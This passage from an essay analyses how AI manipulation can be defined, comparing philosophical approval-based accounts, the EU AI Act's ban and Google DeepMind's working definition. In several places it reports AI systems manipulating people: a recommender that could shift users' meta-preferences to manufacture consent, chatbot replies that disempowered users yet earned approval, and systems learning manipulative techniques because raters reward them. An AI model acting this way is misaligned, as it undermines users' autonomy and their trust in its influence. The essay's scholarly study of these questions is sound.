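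Finally, a system that needs people's permission to change their preferences has an incentive to influence what they will permit. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could aim to change users' meta-preferences first, then change their ordinary preferences with apparent consent. They don't know how easy this would be.

### Approval afterwards

The man whose dislike of immigrants has faded may be glad of it, so perhaps one should ask people afterwards whether they are glad of the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, based on whether people are better off "as judged by themselves".

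*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) divides nudges into three groups. In the first, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps them get what they want, as a signpost does. In the second, people have a self-control problem and the nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, people would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it. The "as judged by themselves" test works well for the first group. It is less reliable for the second, where a person's answer may depend on when they are asked, and it gives little guidance for the third.

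*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes a man who prefers to remain childless for the sake of his friendships, his volunteering and the projects he can pay for. The government nudges him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and to prefer being a parent, and he sincerely says that he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test because it changed the preferences he uses to judge it.

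Being glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor reason to think it was right, even when nobody else influenced it. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but a child conceived three months later will have no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, because she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one. That doesn't show she was right to conceive now.

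A definition could require the person to approve of the influence both before and after it. The nudge towards adoption would then count as manipulation, but the accurate crime figures would again count too, because the person would not have approved of them beforehand.

Evidence from chatbots gives another reason not to rely on approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to disempower users. They defined this as a risk that users would form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often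 than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the chatbot had drafted, and one cluster of conversations included the remark "it wasn't me".

A thumbs-up is approval of an answer, often given within seconds, and users may have liked these answers for harmless reasons. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Still, the contrast between the ratings and the regrets shows that the result can depend on when people are asked.

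Kanwal and Tran try to build approval into a formal constraint on AI systems without encouraging the systems to manufacture it. Their condition of "reflective endorsement" is

$$D(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

where *τ* is the whole course of the interaction, *θ_T* is the person's preferences at the end of it, *D* is how dissatisfied the person is when looking back with those preferences, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction allowed. By itself, the condition is easiest to meet by changing *θ_T*, which is what the government did to the adoptive father. They therefore add limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. They acknowledge that somebody has to set the limits and choose what to measure the shift from, and that these choices are partly normative. For a teaching system, they suggest, the right comparison might be a human tutor.

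### Approval under better conditions

People's actual approval is a poor test of manipulation, because they know too little before the influence and have already been affected by it afterwards. Some philosophers therefore ask what a person would approve of in better conditions. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the most developed version for AI, defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it "tends to move" the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions".

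Conditions are semi-ideal when the person has seen all the available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is. "Available" means open to humanity at large, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney deliberately does not assume that she draws the right conclusions from the information or reasons well, because nobody can observe what a perfectly rational person would choose. A developer who appealed to such a person would be guessing, probably in line with the developer's own values. But researchers could put people in semi-ideal conditions, or something close to them, and see what they choose.

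To "endorse" a choice here means to approve of it for the person's actual situation. A fully informed tourist would not bother to visit the tourist office, but she could still advise her actual, uninformed self to go.

Deception is defined similarly, as moving a person's beliefs further from what she would conclude after considering the evidence, and this is easier to quantify. Suppose a user gives a 30% chance that a supplement improves sleep, but would say 60% after reading the evidence at leisure. A message that raises her estimate to 50% isn't deceptive, because it brings her closer to that considered view. A message that raises it to 95% is deceptive, because it leaves her 35 points away when she started 30 points away.

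The definition has advantages for judging machines. It can be applied without knowing what a model believes or intends. It covers open influence, such as advertising, which Tarsney thinks can be manipulative even when people know about it. It also allows people to trust a reliable system without deliberating, which might otherwise count as bypassing their reason.

Tarsney chose the person's own standard to rule out paternalism by AI systems. If a system could mislead people for their own good, its developer would have to decide what is good for them. But the definition of manipulation doesn't exclude a system that exaggerates the short-term benefits of exercise to get people moving. Many people, fully informed, would endorse exercising more, so the exaggeration is deceptive but doesn't count as manipulating them into exercise. A developer who forbids both deception and manipulation would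 still rule it out. The guilt trip that keeps Tonya away from her abusive partner is harder to rule out, since it need not mislead her and it leads her to do what she would endorse.

The definition would be better if it asked whether a person in semi-ideal conditions would endorse the influence, and not only the choice. Pettigrew points out that someone can be glad of a choice and yet not be glad that a nudge led to it, because they want to direct their own life, mistakes included. Tonya might say that she would rather Irving had reasoned with her. The definition would then depend on how the person was influenced, as most people's idea of manipulation does. But people sometimes accept manipulation. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that an autonomous person need not object to being manipulated, and that courtship may even require it. On the revised test, courtship that both people would endorse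 isn't manipulative. A defender of the test can accept that, but it changes what "manipulation" means.

Defining manipulation by its effects also makes the category broad. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that Tarsney's account of deception includes simple and less dangerous behaviour and gives little help to researchers looking for the mechanisms of deception inside a model. The same is true of an account of manipulation based on effects. If a chatbot gets a museum's opening hours wrong and someone makes a wasted trip, it has moved their choice away from what they would endorse, so the error counts as manipulation. Tarsney might accept this result, because he wants a stricter standard for machines than for people, partly on the grounds that machines can influence millions at once. But it would still be odd to tell the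 public that a mistake about opening hours is manipulation.

### Tarsney's safeguards

In principle, an evaluator could apply the definition by comparing what people choose without the system, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and companies can cheaply produce new variants. The paper therefore proposes two safeguards that bring people closer to semi-ideal conditions as they read.

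"Defensive systems" are AI systems that check other systems' statements and add context, such as a relevant fact that an advertisement leaves out. Developers could train them by rewarding comments that move people towards the conclusions other people reached after long inquiry. "Extreme transparency" would require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to disclose which model produced it, the prompt, and the model's full unedited output. A voter could then see, for example, that a campaign had asked for the most alarming message possible.

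Both safeguards work better against missing information than against misplaced emotion. A note with the statistics on travel to New York might not make Janice feel less guilty about frightening her parents. Somebody also has to decide what context to add. Tarsney would make defensive systems compulsory only with strong assurance that their training was politically neutral, such as by drawing the human feedback from a random sample of the population. Random sampling would prevent capture by a company or a party, but it would not make the system neutral between a majority and a minority, since the sample would contain more of the majority.

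### Who sets the conditions?

People can dispute what counts as "relevant" and what counts as "enough". For example, they may disagree about whether a user should see footage from a slaughterhouse before deciding whether to eat veal. An animal-rights campaigner may say that the footage is the most relevant information there is. A farmer may say that it is upsetting without being informative, and that footage of heart surgery would put people off operations too. If users who watch the footage give up veal and users who only read about it don't, then whether the chatbot is judged manipulative depends on who prepared the material.

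One reply is to include whatever either side considers relevant, which would be enough for many questions. But Tarsney's conditions don't remove people's biases, so the order and wording of the material may still affect what they endorse. If a patient's choice depends on how the surgeon frames the risk, she may have no single considered view for a chatbot to lead her away from.

Removing a person's biases brings back the dispute about what counts as a bias. Pettigrew shows this with Thaler and Sunstein's test, which depends on what the person would approve of if they were free of irrational ways of thinking. Suppose a nudge raises your monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Without it, you would have stayed at £140, because you care much less about your life after retirement than about your life now. If that preference is irrational, you would lose it under the test and approve of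 the nudge, but if it is legitimate, you would keep it and object. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is.

Such a test therefore involves a trade-off. If it makes few corrections, as in Tarsney's version, the result is largely an observable fact, but it includes the person's confusions and prejudices, and it may be unclear why it should count for more than what she actually did. Making more corrections gives the result more authority, but only for people who agree with those corrections.

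Sometimes people may have no settled preference that any set of conditions could reveal. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein treat people's "purified" preferences as the standard, although behavioural economics has found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue more narrowly that people facing a life-changing experience might be happy with either choice, so their own judgement doesn't settle which is better. However much the childless man reads, he won't learn which of his two possible selves should judge the choice.

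These objections affect some choices more than others. If somebody would reject a loan under any reasonable selection of information, a chatbot that gets her to take it fails the test no matter who runs it. An evaluator could try several specifications of the test and report only the verdicts that hold under all of them. This would cover many frauds and bad purchases but leave out most influence on what people care about.

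### Legitimate value change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann addresses that remaining influence, arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because a system that always served its users' present values would keep those values as they are. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* briefly makes the same argument, starting from the premise that human values are malleable.

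Legitimacy here depends on how a person's values change, whatever values result. Ammann compares people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Both may be glad of the change afterwards. Ammann suggests they differ in how far each directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

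This answers two of the objections to endorsement. Elsa's gratitude doesn't excuse the cult, because the cult weakened her ability to leave before it made her grateful. And growth doesn't require a prior preference for the result. Daniel did not yet value jazz, but he acted on an inkling that it might be worth valuing. The man who asked about crime had no such inkling about immigrants, but he asked the question himself and could have stopped reading at any time.

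Ammann's third case is closer to ordinary technology. A recommender shows Finley one video after another about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to change, and the company was after revenue. Ammann finds the case ambiguous and offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete theory. Being able to stop is a matter of degree, and it protects people less once they no longer want to stop. Deciding which methods weaken self-determination also requires a view about which influences leave people in charge of themselves. That is close to the original question about manipulation, although people can probably agree more easily about a cult than about a recommender.

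### How neutral is the person's own standard?

On these definitions, whether the four messages manipulate the smoker depends largely on her own interests and judgement. If quitting is good for her and the course works, none of the messages harms her, though Barnhill could still call the false deadline manipulative because invented deadlines usually leave people worse off. If she had asked the chatbot to push her, she has consented to the frightening story, but probably not to the deadline or the undisclosed fee, since few people who ask for a push are asking for lies or a sales pitch. Once she has quit, she may approve of all four messages. On Tarsney's definition, if she would endorse taking the course, none of the messages manipulates her into it, although the deadline deceives her about enrolment and the selected facts may deceive her about her chances. If she would endorse a cheaper course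 instead, or would rather go on smoking, any of the last three messages that tends to make her enrol is manipulative. The balanced statistics should normally bring her closer to her own considered choice.

Of the three senses of neutrality, this view comes closest to meeting neutrality in use. Two evaluators who disagree about smoking, veal or parenthood can ask the same user the same question and record the same answer, if someone has already decided when to ask, what to show her and how much time to give her. Those decisions are open to dispute, but they are narrower than deciding how she ought to live, and the evaluators can make them publicly before they see any results.

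This definition is less neutral in acceptance, because it assumes that each adult is the final judge of how others may influence her. Many people with very different lives can accept that as a compromise, which is a considerable advantage over a definition based on fitting emotions. But a parent who thinks that children should form their values within a religious tradition may reject it, and so may someone who thinks that a lie is manipulative even when its victim would be grateful for the result.

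## Working definitions in law and company policy

Regulators and companies can't wait until everyone agrees on what manipulation is, and they may not need to. Nearly every definition so far counts the invented enrolment deadline as manipulation, and almost none counts the balanced statistics. A rule could cover the clear cases and leave the rest open. A town can forbid loud music after 11 p.m. even though nobody can say exactly when evening turns into night. But choosing 11 rather than 10 favours people who like parties over people who get up early, and a working definition of manipulation may contain similar choices.

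### Doing without an exact definition

Some philosophers think an exact definition is impossible. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connects it with features such as deception, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, inhibiting rational deliberation and being unethical. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. Janice's guilt trip involves pressure but perhaps no deception, while the friends who plant articles about the calories in alcohol are shrewd but apply no pressure. This would explain why philosophers keep finding counterexamples to one another's definitions. However, because being unethical is one of the features, people who disagree about whether an act is unethical may also disagree about whether it is manipulation.

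Cohen (2025) gives a more detailed cluster account in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*. Cohen thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it through the metaphor of "mechanification", in which one person operates another like a machine. The features that make this metaphor apt include an intention to influence someone in this way, exploited vulnerabilities, departures from what we would expect, "getting into the target's head", a lack of transparency, and effects that the target doesn't want. The more of these features an influence has, and the stronger they are, the closer it comes to a textbook case, with no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

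This works well as a description of how people talk. The false deadline has most of the features. The frightening story has fewer, because it influences the smoker's thinking openly and the smoker may welcome its effect. Cohen can simply call the story slightly manipulative, but a regulator deciding whether to fine the company must choose how many features are enough and which matter most.

Cohen also uses the word in a morally neutral way. On his account, people manipulate each other whenever they use non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities and make a conversation go more smoothly, and social life would be much harder without this. People with different moral views can accept this usage fairly easily, because calling something manipulation doesn't commit them to stopping it. But for the same reason, a lawmaker can't simply ban everything Cohen's account includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia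 adds that people usually call an influence manipulation partly to criticise it, so a neutral usage loses some of what they mean.

Anne Barnhill, who had earlier proposed her own definition of manipulation, argued in 2022 that agreeing on a definition is often less important in applied ethics than identifying what prompted the accusation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Sophie Gibert similarly argued in 2023 that philosophers can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. For the chatbot that selects its facts, Barnhill's approach would replace "Is this manipulation?" with "Should the company disclose its fee?". People might agree that it should even if they disagree about whether to call the chatbot's behavior manipulation. Engineers would also find "disclose commissions" much easier to follow than "don't manipulate".

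A developer must train a chatbot before anyone has complained about most of the things it will do. A list of known problems won't cover those unforeseen cases, which a general instruction not to manipulate is meant to do. Whether a feature is a problem is also a value question. Barnhill's approach has the advantage of making that question easier to see, but somebody still has to answer it.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

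In his 2025 book, also called *Manipulation*, Sunstein aims to define manipulation before judging it. He offers two quite different definitions and doubts that any single one covers all manipulation.

Sunstein also says that defining a word like "manipulation" is something like interpretation as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it. For Dworkin, a good interpretation of a practice has to fit the practice and show it in its best light, so choosing between two definitions that fit equally well depends partly on values. That makes it harder to define manipulation before judging it. Sunstein concedes something close to this when he says that his preferred definitions contain a sort of explanation of why manipulation is presumptively wrong.

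These difficulties matter less for the practical part of Sunstein's project, a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation. He applies it to AI, deepfakes, nudges and "sludge" (obstacles that someone deliberately creates to discourage people). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for such a right, as long as it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate.

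His test cases show why a legal definition of manipulation can reasonably be narrower than the everyday meaning. A hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning fees that add another $90. A father urges his adult child to visit by pointing out that raising children wasn't always fun and that he may not live much longer. One could call both manipulative and still want the law to deal only with the hotel, since few people want courts to supervise what fathers say to their children. But then what the definition includes depends on a view about the proper role of government. Most people would accept that view about fathers, but they disagree much more about how closely the state should supervise advertising.

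### The European Union's ban

The EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices* chapter begins with two bans on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies to sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
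3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, recommend interpreting the rule narrowly.

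The Act does not define "manipulative" or "deceptive", so the Commission suggests definitions. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice, typically by exploiting their cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situation. A technique can count as manipulative even if people are aware of it, as long as they can't control or resist its effect. The ban could therefore apply to some open pressure that the hidden-influence definition leaves out, although probably not to an ordinary guilt trip.

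"Purposefully" suggests intent, but the Commission says no human has to intend the manipulation. A system might pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or learn them because human raters approve of them. The guidelines cite Carroll, Chan and colleagues' review of AI manipulation for the first possibility. If the provider has taken appropriate precautions, "merely incidental" manipulation is exempt, and so are some of the false statements language models make by mistake. This deals sensibly with honest errors like the one about the museum's opening hours. It also lets authorities avoid asking what an AI system wants, though they still have to decide which precautions were appropriate.

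### What counts as an informed decision

The ban depends on norms mostly because of the phrase "informed decision". The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the relevant information, including the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Few people know all this when they make an ordinary decision such as joining a gym, so the authorities need a standard for how much a person should know. The Commission suggests borrowing one from EU consumer law.

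Consumer law uses an imaginary "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts and authorities use their own judgement, not a statistical average, to decide how such a person would typically react. The standard is meant to balance consumer protection against free trade, so a lawmaker who cared more about free trade could imagine a more alert consumer and would then find less manipulation. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

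The average-consumer standard works poorly when a chatbot tailors its messages to one person. A message about dying before one's children grow up might leave most adults unmoved but overwhelm a particular smoker whose father died young. In such cases the Commission allows authorities to consider the specific individual. This solves the problem of tailored messages, but it lets authorities choose between two standards that can produce opposite results.

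The Commission also contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is transparent, gives relevant and accurate information, and respects people's autonomy. Systems that comply with data protection and consumer law are more likely to count as persuading. This helps company lawyers, who already know those laws. But the definition is circular, because the Commission explains material distortion as a degree of "coercion, manipulation, or deception that goes beyond lawful persuasion". Deciding whether a practice is manipulation requires knowing which persuasion is lawful, which in turn depends on what counts as manipulation, so other laws have to determine which persuasion is lawful.

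The EU AI Act's preamble appeals to legitimacy more directly. *Recital 29* describes the techniques at issue as subverting or impairing people's "autonomy, decision-making or free choice". It then states that "common and legitimate commercial practices", for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Facts can settle whether a practice is common, but not whether it is legitimate. An advertiser could argue that emotional advertising is legitimate because everyone is used to it, and a critic could reply that people are used to being manipulated.

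### Harm and the subliminal quit-smoking chatbot

One example in the guidelines closely resembles the health chatbot. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users away from bad habits such as smoking. The Commission says this is unlikely to do significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it. The ban therefore allows a company to influence smokers in ways they can't perceive, as long as the influence is good for them, although other EU laws still apply.

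Few people will object to the Commission's assumption that quitting is good for smokers. But if a chatbot used the same techniques to discourage people from eating meat, or from leaving a religious community, an authority would have to decide whether giving up meat or staying in the community is a benefit before it could weigh the long-term benefits against the temporary discomfort. The harm condition is the most factual part of the ban when the harm is a broken bone or lost savings, but for influence on how people live, it depends on the same disputed theories of welfare as Barnhill's definition.

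Another example in the guidelines relies on consent. The Commission says that an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster isn't manipulative if it is open about this and its users freely agree. So the language app escapes the ban because its users consent, while the quit-smoking chatbot escapes because its users benefit. Both results seem reasonable, but if users consented to something bad for them, the company would escape the ban only if the authority gave more weight to consent than to harm.

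Whether harm is "significant" depends on how severe, widespread and reversible it is, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion ambiguous, particularly for disinformation. A false story about an election, for example, may do very little harm to each reader. The clearest cases involve physical harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits its users' vulnerabilities to get them to exercise without rest or water, and some have heart attacks. The ban applies even if the provider meant only to promote a healthy lifestyle.

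Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits that vulnerability, materially distorts the person's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It doesn't require any particular technique or mention informed decisions. An example is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. Loneliness and grief are not on the list, although a system that exploits them may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The list makes the rule easier to apply, since a person's age is a matter of fact, but it is harder to decide whether a loan offer exploits poverty or merely serves poor customers. The Commission says that banks may use a client's economic situation as an input when their systems protect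 and benefit vulnerable people, so the authority still has to judge what benefits them.

Manipulation that does no significant harm may still break other laws. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, even if the harm is not significant. True statements can also break it if their presentation misleads. A company that invents an enrolment deadline is therefore more likely to break consumer law than the AI Act. But consumer law applies only to commerce, so it would not cover a campaign group whose chatbot used the same trick to collect signatures.

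### Google DeepMind's definition

Companies need definitions for a different purpose, which is to change what their systems do before anyone is harmed. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. It defines exploitation as unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances. It counts both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

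They define a system's output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and does so by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information.
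3. It does this in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

The definition mentions neither intent nor covertness. This is a little surprising, because one of the co-authors, Susser, helped develop the hidden-influence account. The co-authors also include Kenton, whose earlier definition for language agents relied on "faulty" mental states, and Everitt, who worked on incentives. People with such different theories were able to endorse one working definition, which is some evidence for the pragmatic view, though each of them may interpret the definition differently.

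El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Someone might use accurate facts about nutrition to persuade you to give a child a healthy meal, when neither of you knows the child is allergic to it. The outcome is harmful, but there was nothing wrong with how you were persuaded. Like Akbulut and colleagues, they think manipulation always does process harm. A company using this definition would count the subliminal quit-smoking chatbot's hidden cues as manipulative if they were likely to subvert users' decision-making, even if the users became healthier, whereas the EU's ban does not cover that chatbot.

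The condition about decision-making keeps the definition from covering too much. The surgeon who mentions survival while sincerely recommending the operation uses a heuristic without degrading the quality of the patient's decision, so this isn't manipulation. But judging that quality requires a standard for good decisions, which raises the same disputes about reasons, emotions and biases again. The definition of rational persuasion also needs standards for what counts as "sound", "relevant" and "trustworthy".

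The two definitions also don't cover every kind of influence. A chatbot that cheers up a nervous user with a joke gives no evidence and may not exploit any bias. Other influences fit both definitions. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who quotes good research on the benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies, and they admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

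They nevertheless want AI systems to apply it. Their proposed safeguards include prompting a language model to classify text as manipulative and training classifiers on labelled examples. Whoever writes the prompt or labels the examples will decide in practice what counts as degrading someone's decision-making. The same line of work led to Google DeepMind's experiment with 10,101 people, for which Akbulut and colleagues had to turn a very similar definition into a list of cues.

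### The four messages compared

Suppose the stop-smoking course is safe, moderately priced and reasonably effective. The table compares the rules and applies them to the health chatbot. The classifications are interpretations, since no court has considered these messages.

| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | EU consumer law | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
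| Main criterion | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts behaviour | Exploits age, disability, or social or economic situation | Misleading or aggressive commercial practice | Exploits biases or heuristics, or misrepresents information |
| Is harm required? | Yes, significant harm | Yes, significant harm | Not significant harm | Only process harm |
| Where it relies on a norm | "Informed decision", "lawful persuasion" | What counts as exploiting | How an "average consumer" would react | Autonomy, quality and integrity of decisions |
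| Balanced statistics | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Rational persuasion |
| Frightening story | Permitted | Permitted | Probably permitted | Disputable |
| False deadline | Permitted, for lack of significant harm | Permitted, for lack of significant harm | Probably forbidden | Manipulative |
| Selected facts, undisclosed fee | Permitted, for lack of significant harm | Permitted, for lack of significant harm | Probably forbidden | Probably manipulative |

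The AI Act bans none of the four messages, not even the false deadline. That would change if the course cost smokers their savings or used a dangerous drug, because the harm would then be significant. The balanced statistics are acceptable under all the rules. The rules also treat the false deadline as a kind of influence that should concern a regulator or developer, and differ mainly in how much harm it must do before they apply. This supports the idea that people can agree on clear cases without agreeing on a theory. The frightening story is still as difficult as it was for the philosophers. Applying the DeepMind definition would require deciding whether fear improves or degrades the smoker's decision.

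### Who writes the rule

One objection is that a working definition leaves the value choice to whoever writes the rule. The European Commission decided that improving lung health justifies subliminal messages, and EU law sets a standard for how alert an average consumer should be. When a company writes the definition, its staff make such choices for users around the world, who never elected them and mostly don't know the definition exists. People who share the rule-writer's values won't notice these choices, so the rule will seem neutral to them.

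Defenders can reply that laws always involve such choices, and that a published rule at least lets people see them, challenge them and get them changed. The history of the EU's ban supports this. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that, after the European Parliament proposed amendments, lawmakers extended the ban to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques, effects on groups, financial harm, and unintended distortion of behaviour.

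Lawmakers adopted further prohibitions under Article 5 in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their explicit consent. The wording on manipulation stayed the same. Consent works much better as a criterion for intimate images than for manipulation, because a person can agree to or refuse a particular picture. It is much less clear what a smoker would be consenting to when a chatbot's influence develops over months of conversation.

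A rule is easier to challenge when authorities apply it, because their decisions show what its vague words mean. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation of the EU's ban can complain to a national authority. But the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum found, in another post in the series, that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur stresses on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. For now, companies and their critics are mostly arguing about hypothetical examples.

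The reply is weaker for company definitions. Researchers can criticise what El-Sayed and colleagues published, and the company may listen, but users have no vote on the definition, no right to complain under it and no court to interpret it. Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that the value choice can be made fairly, not that there is no such choice. Someone who loses a vote about how much emotional pressure chatbots may use has had a fair hearing but still has to live under other people's view of proper influence.

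### Power over whole populations

Some political philosophers think that asking whether a system manipulates each person misses the larger problem. They are concerned with automated influence, in which companies use AI to analyse people's data and choose what to show them. This rarely affects any one person much, but it can have large effects on a population. In a hypothetical example, a platform that shows political messages to 20 million voters and changes the vote of one in 200 would change 100,000 votes, which could decide a close election.

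The definitions above would probably miss this. The EU's ban mentions groups, but it requires an appreciable impairment of people's ability to decide, and the Commission excludes minor influence. A message that changes one vote in 200 may not appreciably impair anyone. On this argument, the individual voter has only a modest complaint, because an attempt very unlikely to succeed disrespects them less than one almost sure to, and the serious objection is that a few companies have so much power over everybody else.

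Each user's consent isn't enough either, because one person's refusal does nothing to reduce a company's power over the rest. Trust also suffers, because people who believe that a platform is controlling their opponents' opinions have less reason to argue with those opponents in good faith, even if the belief is exaggerated. They can't easily check, because the company has the data on how well its influence works.

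This also weakens the claim that people can challenge a published rule. Critics who want to show that a company breaks its own definition of manipulation, or that the definition leaves out something important, usually need evidence that only the company can collect. Making companies promote more accurate content would give them more control over what people see, and giving that control to governments could be worse. The philosophers who make this argument conclude that the main task is to find legitimate ways to govern such power, which no definition of manipulation, neutral or not, would do.

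They are probably right about elections and news feeds, where small effects add up. But looking for power can't replace looking for manipulation. A very powerful company might send its users only honest, balanced information, and a small clinic with no political influence can still use its one chatbot to manipulate patients with a made-up deadline.

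## Whether people and measurements agree

If manipulation can be defined neutrally, people with different values should agree on whether a conversation contains it. Researchers can test this by showing them the same conversations and comparing their answers. They can also test whether different criteria classify the same AI behaviour as manipulative. If hidden intent, emotional pressure and harm nearly always occurred together, the choice of criterion would matter much less, and developers could use whichever was easiest to measure.

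Agreement is only indirect evidence of neutrality. A panel of advertising executives might all agree that an emotional advertisement is fair because they share a view of advertising that other people reject. Disagreement is ambiguous too, since it may come from vague instructions or missing facts about the speaker. The best evidence that a definition is neutral in use would be agreement among people whose values clearly differ. Even this wouldn't show that the definition is neutral in acceptance, because people can apply a rule consistently and still think it's a bad rule.

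### Ordinary judgements

Few researchers have asked ordinary people what they consider manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), a research agenda, says that only the studies by Osman and Bechlivanidis explicitly address the question. The most international survey of this kind is *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, with 961 participants of 46 nationalities. Each participant described an occasion when they suspected they had been unconsciously manipulated, then rated how aware, free and concerned they had been. Marketing was the most common setting (45% of participants), compared with 11% for the media and 3% for politics. Country, age, religiosity, political affiliation and education did not reliably predict most of the ratings. The researchers took this to suggest "near universally shared beliefs" about unconscious manipulation.

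This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because participants chose their own examples and so weren't judging the same cases. A conservative and a progressive could each describe an advertisement by the other side and give identical ratings, yet disagree about both advertisements. The question also presupposed that the influence was unconscious, so the answers can't show whether people count guilt trips as manipulation. The answers do count against the philosophical claim that manipulation literally bypasses a person's choice, because participants typically thought they had kept some freedom to choose.

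People seem to agree more readily about extreme cases. Surveys have found that Europeans tend to reject subliminal advertising in cinemas, even when it is meant to discourage smoking and overeating. But the EU's ban would probably permit a chatbot that used subliminal messages to help people quit smoking.

A more direct test is to keep the technique the same and change its purpose. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers did this with nudges, such as default options, in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (2017). American adults and practising policymakers judged the general use of a nudge more ethical when it was illustrated with a policy that suited their politics. People were also more likely to call the nudge manipulative when they opposed its aim, according to *dont nudge my politics*, Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the research. When Tannenbaum and colleagues removed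 the partisan cues, the political differences disappeared.

Perhaps people share a standard and politics only distorts how they apply it. If so, evaluators could hide the cause a chatbot was promoting and ask people to judge only its methods. This would work well for the hidden-influence definition, since what a voter knew doesn't depend on which party benefited. It would work badly for definitions that depend on whether an emotion fits the situation, because people can't judge whether a chatbot made someone feel too guilty about cooking veal without knowing what the guilt was about.

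### Labelling conversations

AI researchers have collected many more judgements, because they need labelled examples to train and test programs that detect manipulation. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 college students whether dialogues from film scripts contained manipulation. Three students labelled each of the 4,000 dialogues in the final collection.

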